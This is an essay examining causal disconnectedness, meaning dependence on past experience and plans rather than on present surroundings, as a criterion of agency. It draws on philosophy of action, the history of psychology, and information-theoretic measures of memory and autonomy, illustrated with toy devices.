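# Causal Disconnectedness as a Criterion of Agency

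## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Causal disconnectedness is a proposed criterion of agency, meant to distinguish things that act from things that merely move. According to the proposal, an agent's immediate situation does not determine what it does, and its actions also depend on remote causes such as past experience and plans for the future. For example, a woman carries an umbrella under a clear sky because she heard the forecast that morning and plans to take a walk in the evening. A stone on a hillside is not an agent under this criterion because its movement depends on the forces acting on it now.

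Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists use the word "agent" to mean different things. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, an essay on agency in biology, acknowledges that without an agreed definition the term can mean more or less whatever one likes. The proposal's terms therefore need to be defined before anyone can test it.

In the most general terms, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. The entry also notes that in a very broad sense agency is almost everywhere, since any two things in a causal relationship can be said to act on each other. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) reserves "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system with a certain internal architecture. The proposal is about agents in this sense, though the evidence for it comes from what systems do on particular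 occasions. At the start, "action" has to mean any movement or other output of the system, because the criterion would be circular if actions were by definition something only agents perform.

The immediate situation is the state of a system's surroundings when it acts, including the stimuli that reach it. The internal state is whatever inside the system at that moment affects what it does next, including memory traces and stored plans. The immediate situation excludes the internal state, which matters a great deal because the woman still remembers the forecast from breakfast when she is on the street. If her memory counted as part of her situation, her situation would explain the umbrella.

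*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) treats drawing a boundary between a system and its surroundings as a critical step in deciding whether the system has agency, and one that different observers can take differently. For example, if the boundary around a shopper runs along his skin, the written list he follows is a stimulus he responds to, but if the boundary includes the list, it is a stored plan and part of his internal state. The paper's argument is purely philosophical so far, with no formal result, but the example is enough to show that judging a system causally disconnected requires first choosing a boundary.

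A proximal cause, such as the stimulus now at the senses, stands next to the action in the causal chain. A distal cause is separated from the action by many intermediate steps, and usually by time or distance. The proposal requires that a distal cause still make a difference when the present surroundings stay the same. Suppose a glacier left a stone on a hillside ten thousand years ago. The stone has a distal cause but doesn't meet the requirement, because it would roll the same way if a lorry had dropped it there last week, in the same position and under the same forces. A woman who takes her umbrella because the morning's forecast was for rain does meet it, since she would have left the umbrella at home if the forecast had been dry, even with the street exactly the same.

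### Three claims in one

The proposal joins three claims that are easy to run together:

1. The system's immediate situation does not fix its actions.
2. Its actions depend on its remote past, above all on its past experience.
3. Its actions depend on its plans for the future.

A system that meets the first claim is the opposite of a reactive system, whose action at each moment depends only on its present input. *Feedback is central to agency* gives the standard example of a reactive system, a thermostat that turns on the heater whenever the observed temperature is below the target. In biology, the closest idea to the first claim is a condition from Potter and Mitchell's *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022). They hold that an agent's behaviour must not be predictable from external states alone, since otherwise the environment would be the only cause of its behaviour. They argue that organisms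 meet this condition because they are always active, so a stimulus alters activity already under way rather than starting it, and because incoming information is seldom rich enough to single out one course of action.

However, even a wound-up clock is independent of its surroundings, so this independence is not enough for agency. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha complains in Quanta Magazine that "agency" often looks like a fancy synonym for behavioural plasticity, the ability to respond in different ways to the same stimulus, which biologists have always known about. He would be right about this proposal if it made only its first claim.

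Dependence on the past adds a more specific condition. Potter and Mitchell distinguish the triggering cause of a piece of behaviour from its structuring causes, which explain why the system is set up to respond to that trigger in that way. The sound of a tin opening triggers the cat's trip to the kitchen, and the structuring cause is months of being fed after that sound. Potter and Mitchell also count the experiences of all the cat's ancestors, whose survival or death shaped its nervous system. This extension would leave the proposal unable to separate agents from other living things. Natural selection shaped the knee-jerk reflex too, so everything a living thing does would count as a response to the remote past, and a reflex would qualify in the same way as the umbrella example. The proposal therefore needs to count only what has happened to the system itself.

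Plans are an unusual kind of distal cause. She carries the umbrella for an evening walk that has not happened and may never happen. She is affected by a plan about the evening, which she formed earlier and still holds. Ferrero (2022), writing on agency over time, starts from the fact that nobody can act at a distance. We can get what we want in the future only through the effects of what we do now, or by relying on what we will do later. Seen this way, dependence on plans is dependence on the past and on the present internal state, except that this state is about something in the future.

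A system can depend on its past without planning ahead, as a dog does when it salivates at a bell. It can also plan without depending on its past. A chess program that searches afresh at every turn, with no record of earlier moves, looks far ahead, but the current position completely determines its move, so it is also a reactive system by the definition above. Anyone who defends the proposal has to decide whether such a program counts as an agent because it looks ahead or fails to count because its past makes no difference to its moves. The formula "responds to distal causes" does not settle this on its own.

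The criterion is most sensibly read as requiring only that some of a system's actions depend on distal causes while its surroundings stay the same. A puff of air almost entirely determines a person's blink, but people are still agents.

### Disconnected, but not uncaused

Actions have causes under the proposal, although the word "disconnected" suggests otherwise. In the umbrella example, the action has many causes, most of them outside the street. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of views on which an agent may start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention, and some of their defenders appeal to acts of will that nothing causes.

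The proposal requires that remote experience or plans help settle what an agent does, so randomness is not enough. In an online discussion of a thought experiment about intention, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel considers a rock balanced on a mountain peak, described in too little detail to determine which way it will fall. He observes that we would not say the rock has possible actions. Its surroundings, so described, do not fix what it does, but no remote experience or plan helps settle it either. He adds that a human being has no "actions" within a sufficiently deterministic description, and that talk of options makes sense only in a coarse-grained model of the world, which leaves out most of the detail.

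The proposal is neutral on determinism. It claims only that an agent's present surroundings do not fix its action on their own. The surroundings and the agent's internal state together may fix it completely. For example, a vending machine can be fully deterministic, but what it does when a customer presses the button still depends on whether someone inserted a coin a minute ago.

Potter and Mitchell, by contrast, require indeterminacy at the lowest physical level. It is one of their eight conditions for agent causation, the idea that a whole organism, and not just some part of it, can cause what it does. Their worry is that if the microphysical state of the world at one moment fixed the state at the next, particles would cause everything and the organism would cause nothing. They hold that indeterminacy is necessary but not sufficient for higher-level causation. Their argument concerns how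 large-scale causes relate to small-scale ones. That is a separate question from whether an action depends on the morning's forecast or only on the state of the street, which one can settle without any view about quantum mechanics.

### Stimulus and response

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from an old dispute in psychology. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists, most outspokenly John B. Watson, tried to explain behaviour as responses to stimuli, without reference to inner goals or plans. They recognised that the past affects behaviour, since conditioning is an effect of past experience. Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at a signal because it had earlier been paired with food. In the simplest versions of the theory, though, training built a connection between stimulus and response, and from then on the stimulus triggered the response. These versions therefore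 conflict with the proposal mainly over its first and third claims.

Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, and Egon Brunswik, who studied perception, established the term "distal" in psychology with *The Organism and the Causal Texture of the Environment* (1935). An animal's success depends on distal objects such as food, predators and paths, but only proximal cues reach its senses. A cue is at best a probable sign of the object that produced it, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina. Tolman and Brunswik argued that an animal copes by forming something like hypotheses about which cues go with which objects, and which objects lead to which goals. Its behaviour stays organised around the distal object even when the cues and movements vary.

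Brunswik used "distal" to mean remote in space, out in the world rather than at the sense organ, whereas in the proposal it mainly means remote in time. The difference affects what counts as evidence. A frog that snaps at a fly is responding to a distal object in Brunswik's sense, but the fly is part of the frog's immediate situation, so the frog might still be a purely reactive system. Evidence that an animal tracks things around it through ambiguous cues is therefore not enough to show that it is causally disconnected from them.

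Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior* comes closer. Skinner had treated utterances as responses controlled by stimuli, so that someone in front of a painting says "Dutch" because of subtle properties of the canvas. Chomsky pointed out that the same person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or asked whether a companion remembered last summer's camping trip. One can always name a property of the painting that "controlled" the remark, but only after hearing it, so the notion of control explains nothing. He added that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having been stimulated by the man or the city.

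Kenneth MacCorquodale defended Skinner in a 1970 reply, arguing that Skinner treated the stimulus as only one of several variables that act on a speaker together. If so, Chomsky's examples count against control by the present stimulus but not against control by the speaker's history. This is only a small problem for the proposal, which itself asserts dependence on history. However, the examples directly support only the proposal's first claim. It is plausible that the remark about the camping trip depends partly on what happened last summer, but Chomsky did not set out to prove it. Neuroscientists later took up a related idea called "freedom from immediacy", the ability to delay, withhold or prepare an action instead of responding instantly.

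### The standard account of action

Philosophers mostly approach agency differently. The account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls standard goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. It starts from intentional action, which is closely tied to acting for a reason, and derives other actions from it. For example, if someone intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar still counts as their action because turning on the light was intentional. Davidson added a causal theory, which holds that an action is intentional when mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way. An agent is then a being organised so that its mental states can cause its movements in this way.

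The two accounts give the same verdict on the umbrella case, but on different grounds. On the standard account, the woman acts because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. She has this desire and belief as she picks up the umbrella, and they qualify because of their content, regardless of how long she has had them. The proposal instead appeals to the forecast and the plan. Someone who notices a ten-pound note on the pavement and stoops to pick it up clearly acts intentionally, but the proposal requires a remote cause, perhaps his having learned what money is. The difference between the accounts has narrowed since Davidson's early papers, because many philosophers, notably Michael Bratman, now think that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs and have their own role in long-term planning.

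The best-known difficulty for the causal theory is saying what "in the right way" means. A desire can accidentally cause the movement that would satisfy it, for instance by making the person so nervous that his hand slips, and then he has not acted intentionally. The proposal faces a similar difficulty. A man who broke his leg as a child may still limp as an adult. His gait depends on an event in his past and not on the pavement, yet the limp is not an exercise of agency. To exclude such cases, the proposal needs an account of which ways of depending on the past count. The phrase "past experience" suggests an answer, since the fracture shaped his leg without teaching him anything, but it does not provide a full account.

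An advantage of causal disconnectedness as a criterion is that it requires neither language nor beliefs, so in principle one could look for it in a rat or a machine. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that taking human intentional action as the model makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. Davidson himself thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which would leave humans as the only intentional agents. However, the philosopher of biology James DiFrisco, quoted in Quanta Magazine, holds that "agency" takes its meaning from human talk of intentions and deliberation, and that it is unclear how to apply the word where those notions do not fit.

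### What kind of condition it might be

Even if agents typically respond to distal causes, several different claims about agency could be at issue, and some are far easier to refute than others. The strongest, the distal criterion, defines agents by their causal disconnectedness.

| Reading | What it amounts to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system is an agent if and only if it is causally disconnected | One agent without the property, or one non-agent with it |
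| Necessary condition | Every agent is causally disconnected | An agent whose surroundings fix everything it does |
| Sufficient condition | Every causally disconnected system is an agent | A non-agent whose actions depend on distal causes |
| Matter of degree | The more its actions depend on distal causes, the more a system is an agent | Clear cases that fall in the wrong order |
| Symptom | Agents usually have the property and other things usually lack it | A general failure of the two to go together; single exceptions do no harm |

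Potter and Mitchell combine these readings. They treat each of their eight conditions as both necessary and a dimension along which organisms vary, and they hold that only the whole set justifies calling something an agent. Two of the eight are activity that comes from within and dependence on history, so on their view responsiveness to distal causes could not define agency by itself. Mitchell went further in an interview with Quanta Magazine, doubting that any fixed list should divide things into agents and non-agents, because he does not think agency is all-or-none.

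A counterexample to the criterion is only as strong as our confidence about whether the thing in question is an agent. Nearly everyone will accept that a vending machine is not an agent, so if it has the property because it registered a coin a minute ago, that counts against the claim that the property is sufficient for agency. People disagree about whether a bacterium is an agent, so some will conclude from an experiment that the criterion has failed, while others will conclude from the same experiment that it has identified an unexpected agent.

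## Formal theory: measuring dependence on the remote past

The umbrella case is easy to judge because we already know about the forecast. With a bacterium or an unfamiliar robot, an observer has to work out from the behaviour itself whether remote events affect it. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 as a mathematics of communication, lets us state that question exactly and put a number on the answer.

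Write a system's action at time t as

Aₜ = f(Sₜ, Eₜ)

where Sₜ is the internal state, Eₜ is the state of the surroundings, and f is the rule that turns the two into an action. The proposal's immediate situation is Eₜ alone. In a reactive system the internal state makes no difference, so Aₜ = f(Eₜ). In other systems Sₜ may carry traces of earlier surroundings, and if the street stays the same, the morning's forecast can reach the umbrella only by that route. Any randomness inside the system also counts as part of Sₜ.

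### Two tests

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about something, in bits. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none, because we know the result in advance. The conditional entropy H(Aₜ | Eₜ) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, after we learn the state of the surroundings. It provides a weak test of causal disconnectedness:

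H(Aₜ | Eₜ) > 0

A system passes if someone who knew its present surroundings completely would still be unsure what it would do. This condition formalizes the proposal's first claim and is close to Potter and Mitchell's condition that external states alone must not make behaviour predictable. But a random device also passes, and the proposal requires more than randomness.

A stronger test uses conditional mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty that remains when we already know another. If Eₚₐₛₜ stands for the earlier states of the surroundings, then

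I(Aₜ; Eₚₐₛₜ | Eₜ) = H(Aₜ | Eₜ) − H(Aₜ | Eₜ, Eₚₐₛₜ)

The first term on the right is our uncertainty when we know only the present surroundings, and the second is our uncertainty when we also know the past ones. A system passes the stronger test if the difference is above zero. Any system that passes it also passes the weak test, because knowing the past cannot remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with.

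*Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) applies a closely related quantity to agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. It estimates the mutual information between an agent's past behaviour and its current action, which gives a lower bound on how much memory the agent uses, whatever its internal design.

### Four devices and a coin

Suppose the surroundings consist of a single light, and someone tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether it is on (1) or off (0). Four simple devices stand in front of the light, each of which outputs 1 or 0.

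| Device | Output | Weak test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | The present toss | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Noise source | A fresh toss of its own coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Repeater | The previous toss | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Comparer | 1 if the present and previous tosses differ, otherwise 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The reflex fails both tests because the present toss determines its output. The noise source passes the weak test with the highest score possible for a two-valued output, but it scores 0 on the stronger test because even all the earlier tosses together would not help us predict its next output.

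The present toss doesn't help predict the repeater's output, because it is independent of the previous toss. Knowing the previous toss removes all the uncertainty, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Faults lower the score smoothly. If the repeater gives the wrong output one time in ten, knowing the previous toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the stronger test gives a score of 0.53 bits.

The comparer's rule is exclusive or (XOR). Its output is 1 with probability 1/2 whether the previous toss was heads or tails, so it is statistically independent of that toss taken alone. But given the present toss, the previous one determines the output. A shopkeeper who rearranges the window whenever the weather has changed since yesterday follows the same rule. Someone who looked for a correlation between the rearranging and yesterday's weather would find none and might conclude that the past played no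 part. The stronger test avoids this mistake by holding the present fixed.

The repeater is a serious problem for the distal criterion. It is just a delay line, a component that outputs whatever signal it received a fixed time earlier. An echo off a cliff works the same way. The returning sound depends on what someone shouted two seconds ago, even if there is silence now, and nobody thinks the cliff is an agent. Passing the stronger test is therefore not sufficient for agency. The comparer at least combines the past with the present, but a few switches and a memory cell are enough to build one.

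The size of the score is also a poor measure of the degree of agency. A person who thinks for a week and then answers yes or no can score at most 1 bit on that answer, while a cable that delays a piece of recorded music can score thousands of bits.

### Why observation is not enough

Both tests use probabilities that an observer could collect by watching, and these can be misleading. If the repeater is in a room where the light is always on, its output is always 1. The past never varies, so knowing it cannot reduce anyone's uncertainty, and the stronger test gives 0 even though the device still stores the light's previous state and uses it as before. If the light instead alternates strictly between on and off, its present state reveals its previous one, and the score is again 0. The repeater's output is then always the opposite of the light's present state, so its record looks the same as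 that of a reflex that inverts its input.

The cure is an intervention, which means setting the earlier light from outside. An experimenter in the room with the constant light could switch it off for one step, switch it back on, and see whether the output changes. The comparison is between

p(Aₜ | set Eₜ₋₁ = 0, set Eₜ = 1) and p(Aₜ | set Eₜ₋₁ = 1, set Eₜ = 1)

For the repeater, these two distributions differ completely. The experimenter has to choose the settings rather than copy their natural frequencies, because copying them would leave the light on in this room. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, handled a similar problem by intervening to make every state equally likely, so the scores do not depend on what the simulated agents encountered.

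Passive observation can also give a system too high a score. Suppose a lamp follows an external timer that is missing from the observer's record of the surroundings. The lamp then looks unpredictable and passes the weak test, although the timer controls it entirely. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, reproduced this error in a small simulated world by measuring empowerment, roughly the number of bits by which a system's choice of actions can influence what happens outside it. Empowerment was 1 bit when the model treated an externally imposed schedule as the system's own choice, and 0 when it treated the schedule as external.

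The stronger test can fail in the same way. A thermometer responds to the current temperature. If an observer records only the clouds, yesterday's clouds may help predict the reading even when today's are known, so the thermometer will seem to have a memory. Dann and colleagues observed their agents without intervening, which makes their method easy to apply but prone to errors of this sort when the record is incomplete.

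### Does the present screen off the past?

Anyone who accepts Aₜ = f(Sₜ, Eₜ) also has to accept a consequence that looks damaging to the proposal. If we know both the internal state and the surroundings, we know the action, and the past has nothing to add:

I(Aₜ; Eₚₐₛₜ | Sₜ, Eₜ) = 0

In other words, the complete present state, internal and external, screens off the past. The equation still holds if the rule gives only probabilities, provided they depend only on the present. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) makes the same assumption in its model of a living thing and its environment. In that model, once the complete present state of both is known, their earlier histories do not improve predictions.

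The objection is that reaching for the umbrella is then as tied to the present as the knee-jerk reflex. The woman's hand is moved by a memory trace that is in her brain as she reaches. The forecast caused that trace, but it is now over. She counts as disconnected from her immediate situation only if the description of that situation leaves out the trace.

The proposal deliberately leaves out the internal state. Whether the surroundings alone fix an action still has a definite answer, which differs between the umbrella and the knee jerk. Screening off also does not show that the forecast was not a cause. In a row of ten dominoes, the fall of the ninth screens off the first from the tenth, yet the tenth falls because someone pushed the first. The objection would succeed against a theory on which the past acts directly across a gap in time, but the proposal does not need such a theory.

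The drawback of this reply is that the result depends on where one draws the boundary, as it did with the shopper's list. Suppose the repeater writes each toss on a slip of paper and reads the slip one step later. If the paper is part of the device, the device scores 1 bit on both tests. If the paper is part of the surroundings, the device is merely responding by reflex to what is on the paper, and it scores 0 on both.

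It is also unclear how much of the outside world Eₜ should include. If it includes everything beyond the woman's skin, it includes the website that still shows the morning's forecast. Anyone who knew Eₜ would then know the forecast, so the stronger test would give 0 even if she hasn't looked at the site since breakfast. Hardly anything could pass the test with Eₜ this broad, because the world contains so many records of its past.

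In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) group together states of the environment that would have the same influence on the agent's next memory state, whatever its memory is now, and count each group as one perception. Since she isn't looking at the website, a forecast of rain on it and a forecast of sunshine fall into the same group. Albantakis's measures likewise use the state of an agent's sensors in place of the whole environment.

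A record outside an agent and a memory inside it may be exact copies. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), a paper on how to tell individual patterns apart in simulated worlds, points out that no information-theoretic property of their contents can distinguish exact copies. Its measure of separation between individuals therefore uses interventions. In the umbrella example, changing the website while leaving her memory alone would show which copy of the forecast matters.

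### How long is "immediate"?

The criterion requires a choice of how long the present lasts, as well as a boundary. In the coin example, the present lasts one toss. If it covers the last two tosses instead, the previous toss is part of the immediate situation, and the repeater scores 0 on both tests. In general, a repeater with a delay of d steps scores 1 bit if the present covers at most d tosses, including the latest, and 0 if it covers more.

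The same choice has to be made for real systems. A tap below the knee produces a kick after a few hundredths of a second. If the immediate situation lasts only a thousandth of a second, the tap is already in the past when the leg moves, so even the simplest textbook reflex passes the stronger test. If it lasts a lifetime, it includes the forecast and everything else that has happened to the woman, and only chance or what she was born with could make her causally disconnected.

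A reasonable lower limit on the length of the present is the time a signal takes to travel through the system from input to output. An upper limit is harder to justify. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their own approach also depends on the choice of time scale, since the regularities they look for are likely to vanish over very short or very long intervals. They hope to find the time scales that suit a system through the analysis itself. A defender of the proposal could also avoid a single cut-off by reporting the score for every possible length of the present, as a curve that shows how far back events can lie and still make a difference. That would favour treating causal disconnectedness as a matter of degree, though a delay line with a very long delay would still score very highly.

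### Autonomy as a rival measure

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, put forward a measure that looks at first like a finished version of the proposal. They wanted to quantify how far a system determines its own course, and they took as given a division between the system, with state Sₜ, and its environment, with state Eₜ. Here the present surroundings affect the system's next state, so the time index runs one step later than in the two tests above. Their first measure is

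I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

The measure is how much information the system's present state provides about its next state when we already know the environment's history over m earlier steps. Conditioning on that history removes any regularity that the environment has imposed. For example, if a leaf stays warm for a minute because the sun is shining on it throughout, its warmth does not add to the measure.

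Bertschinger and colleagues say the measure works well when the system has no influence on its environment and the two do not act in combination. When the system fully controls its environment, they drop the conditioning and use the mutual information I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ). An alarm clock, for example, predicts when its owner gets up, but she set it the night before. Treating it as a purely outside influence would subtract the effect of her own action from her score.

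Most organisms fall between the extremes. Krakauer and colleagues show where the ambiguity comes from by splitting the total information about the next state in two ways:

I(Sₜ, Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ) + I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ)

I(Sₜ, Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ) + I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ)

Both lines have the same total, but the first attributes whatever the system and the environment both predict to the system, and the second attributes it to the environment. Statistics alone cannot establish which attribution is right, so Bertschinger and colleagues defined a causal version of their measure, which resolves the ambiguity if one knows how the parts interact. The causal version does not help with combinations such as XOR, where neither the system's state nor the environment's predicts the result without the other, and where there may be no fact about which of them is responsible.

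The measure improves on the weak test by giving pure noise a score of 0. A fifth device, the keeper, tosses its own coin once at the start and outputs the result ever after, like someone who picks a plan at random in the morning and sticks to it all day. The stronger test gives the keeper 0 because its toss did not come from the surroundings, but the measure registers that the keeper's present state perfectly predicts its next state. The following scores assume that the repeater's state consists of its stored toss and its output.

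| Device | Stronger test | Autonomy, given the present toss | Autonomy, given the whole history of tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise source | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Repeater | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Keeper | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The repeater's row shows the conflict with the proposal. Its autonomy is 1 bit if we condition only on the present toss, but 0 if we also condition on the previous toss, which leaves no uncertainty about its next state. If we condition on the environment's whole history, a system governed entirely by its remote past counts as determined from outside. So does the woman with the umbrella, to the extent that the forecast and her upbringing explain what she does.

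Simple algebra shows how deep the disagreement goes. Rearranging the definition of the stronger test gives

H(Aₜ | Eₜ) = I(Aₜ; Eₚₐₛₜ | Eₜ) + H(Aₜ | Eₜ, Eₚₐₛₜ)

What the present surroundings don't determine can be split into a part that past surroundings explain and a part that they don't. The proposal's claim about past experience concerns the first part, but an autonomy measure that conditions on the entire past can include only the second.

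Albantakis encountered the problem in simulated agents, which were small networks with at most four internal units. They evolved to follow a path where symbols marked the left and right turns. In one version of the task, the symbols had fixed meanings. In two others, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so agents benefited from learning what a symbol meant and storing the answer. Among agents that completed every path, autonomy conditioned on their last four sensor states was close to 0 bits in the version with fixed symbols and about 1 bit in the other two.

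That bit probably records which way a symbol points in the current trial, though it must record something else in two of the sixteen successful agents in the hardest version, which had no working sensor for the symbols. If it does record the symbol's direction, the agents got it from their surroundings, but earlier than the four steps included in the calculation. Albantakis notes that the score might fall to zero with a longer history, and that for a large enough m the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. The study's conclusion is close to the proposal: "Memory does provide a system with autonomy from the immediacy of the environment."

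Others who work on autonomy share this intuition. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that autonomy is a decoupling from the environment's immediate control. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a research report on the original measure, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Whether memory of the environment should count for or against a system depends on what one wants to know. A historian who asks where a person's opinions came from may deduct everything that person learned from others, but there is no reason to deduct it when asking whether the scene in front of that person controls what she does.

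The version that conditions only on the present, I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ), therefore suits the proposal best. It counts stored experience and plans that began inside the system, but not fresh noise. It is still far from a definition of agency. A clock with twelve positions, observed at a random hour, scores log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. A pebble painted either red or blue scores 1 bit by keeping its colour, because the formula measures whether a state persists, not whether it affects what the system does.

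### Action as an open alternative

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and some patterns, such as the glider, travel across the grid. Since the rules determine everything that happens, it is hard to see what it would mean for a glider to act. Biehl and Polani define action by comparing possible histories. A pattern performs an action at time t if there is another possible history in which a different pattern occupies the same cells, the surroundings at t are the same, and the two patterns differ at the next step.

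They then apply this definition to an agent with a memory Mₜ in an environment Eₜ, and prove that there are actions at time t if and only if

H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) > 0

This is the weak test with the next memory state in place of the action. Biehl and Polani take the quantity from Bertschinger and colleagues, who use it to measure non-heteronomy, the property of not being ruled by something else. The quantity is at most log n when the agent has n alternatives.

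Since this is the weak test, it has the same weakness. Biehl and Polani concede that their reasoning makes every random event an action, which they find counterintuitive. They rely on the choice of which patterns count as entities, and on a future account of goals, to exclude such cases. They also recognise that goals might not be enough, since a random number generator can help achieve a goal. In his thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Biehl presents the definition as one option and expects several others to coincide with conditions of this kind.

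Biehl and Polani explain non-heteronomy as not being determined by the history of the environment, but their formula conditions only on the environment's present state. The repeater's next state is uncertain given the present toss, so it counts as acting under their formula, even though the history of tosses determines everything it does. Biehl and Polani mention that one can extend the definition by requiring the surroundings to match over an interval before the action. With an interval of two tosses, the repeater no longer counts as acting, and the conflict over the environment's history returns.

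Their definition also makes an action unpredictable to every observer in the surroundings. If two patterns with different futures can occur in identical surroundings, no observer there can tell which is present, and any observer who once knew must have lost all trace of the difference. This is awkward for the umbrella case. Suppose the forecast settles what the woman does, and a neighbour on the street remembers the forecast too. If the neighbour's memory counts as part of the surroundings, then taking the umbrella is not an action, but it would become one if the neighbour forgot. The proposal can avoid this result by limiting the immediate situation to what reaches the woman's senses.

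### Where an act begins

Another approach starts from the mechanism that triggers an action. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, point out that one can trace a movement from the muscles back to motor neurons and then to the motor cortex without finding a clear point where the act began. They argue that causes on a single level lead either to an endless regress or to a circle, and they look for the beginning on a higher level of description.

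The idea that a higher level can affect a lower one has a well-known difficulty. The average temperature of a room supervenes on its molecules, so it cannot change unless something about the molecules changes. It therefore seems unable to change first and bring about a change in them. Ohmura and colleagues reply that a system needs several supervening quantities, combined in an expression. The value of the expression supervenes on the lower level, but in their account the sequence of indices that determines which expression is in force does not, so that sequence can follow laws of its own.

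As a rough analogy, a heating controller might regulate either the average temperature of two rooms or the difference between them. Both quantities supervene on the molecules of air, but the state of the air does not determine which one the controller is regulating. In the model, this selection affects the physical level through feedback control. The system comes to rest when it reaches its target and moves again when the target changes.

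Ohmura and colleagues assign the role of the "I" to the higher-level process, which changes discrete states such as beliefs and desires in light of current and past experience. On their account, a movement is an act because its cause arises inside the system, and remote causes matter because they inform the higher-level process. Responsiveness to distal causes would then be part of how agents work, but not what defines them. They also distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new goals, and the self-determination that philosophers discuss in debates about free will. A delay line has no goal, so it would not reach even the lowest level.

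Their account presupposes the boundary between system and environment, so it does not remove that drawback. A critic could also question whether the selecting sequence is independent of the lower level. In a physical controller, some component must store which quantity is in force. If the lower level includes that component, the selection supervenes on the lower level like everything else, and the independence seems to come from leaving the component out.

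Ohmura and colleagues also hold that statistical analysis cannot establish causation between levels unless one identifies the mechanism that transmits it. The two tests do not have to establish causation between levels, as they concern only whether earlier surroundings affect later actions. Even with interventions, though, the tests cannot distinguish a repeater from a controller that chooses today's target according to yesterday's weather if both produce the same outputs.

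## Philosophy of action: past learning, future plans and present control

A delay line's output and a person's keeping a promise both depend on something that happened earlier, and a measure of statistical dependence does not distinguish them. Philosophers of action have tried to say what else must be true for a movement to count as something the agent did. Some look at how the agent learned to respond as it does, and others at the intentions it formed in advance. Harry Frankfurt's objection applies to both, because he held that a movement is an action because the agent controls it while it is happening.

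### Triggering and structuring causes

Potter and Mitchell distinguish a triggering cause, such as the sound of the cat's tin, from a structuring cause, such as the months of feeding. This distinction goes back to Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). His *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004) describes a structuring cause as an event that causes a triggering cause to produce its effect.

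*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates the distinction with a garage door that opens when the day gets warm. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and current flows to the motor. This explains how the door opened, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner found that an open garage cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke.

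Dretske needed the distinction because the same behaviour seems to have two competing explanations. A man walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is beer in the fridge, but he also walks there because nerve impulses make his muscles contract. If neuroscience can explain every movement, his reasons seem redundant. Dretske's solution was to treat behaviour as a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. Neuroscience explains how C causes M, while the man's reasons help explain why C causes M rather than some other movement.

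His model case is a rat in a cage with a light and a lever. Before training, some state of the rat's brain, C, already occurs whenever the light is on, so in Dretske's terms it indicates the light. It doesn't yet make the rat do anything. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. Pressing brings food only when the light is on, and over many trials C comes to cause pressing. From then on the light triggers the press, and the history of rewards is the structuring cause. C gained control of the paw because it indicated the light. If the food had depended on a tone, a state that indicated the tone would have gained control instead. Dretske says that C now has the function of indicating the light, and he counts it as a simple kind of belief.

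The trained rat's behaviour depends on its past. Suppose a second rat was rewarded with food for pulling a chain when the light was on, and both rats are now in identical cages with a lever and a chain. When the light comes on, one presses the lever and the other pulls the chain because of what happened to them weeks ago. But the rats also fit the old stimulus-response picture, since after training the light sets off the trained response every time, and nothing from the last hour need make any difference. A structuring cause can therefore make behaviour depend on the remote past without making the animal any more independent of the stimulus when it acts.

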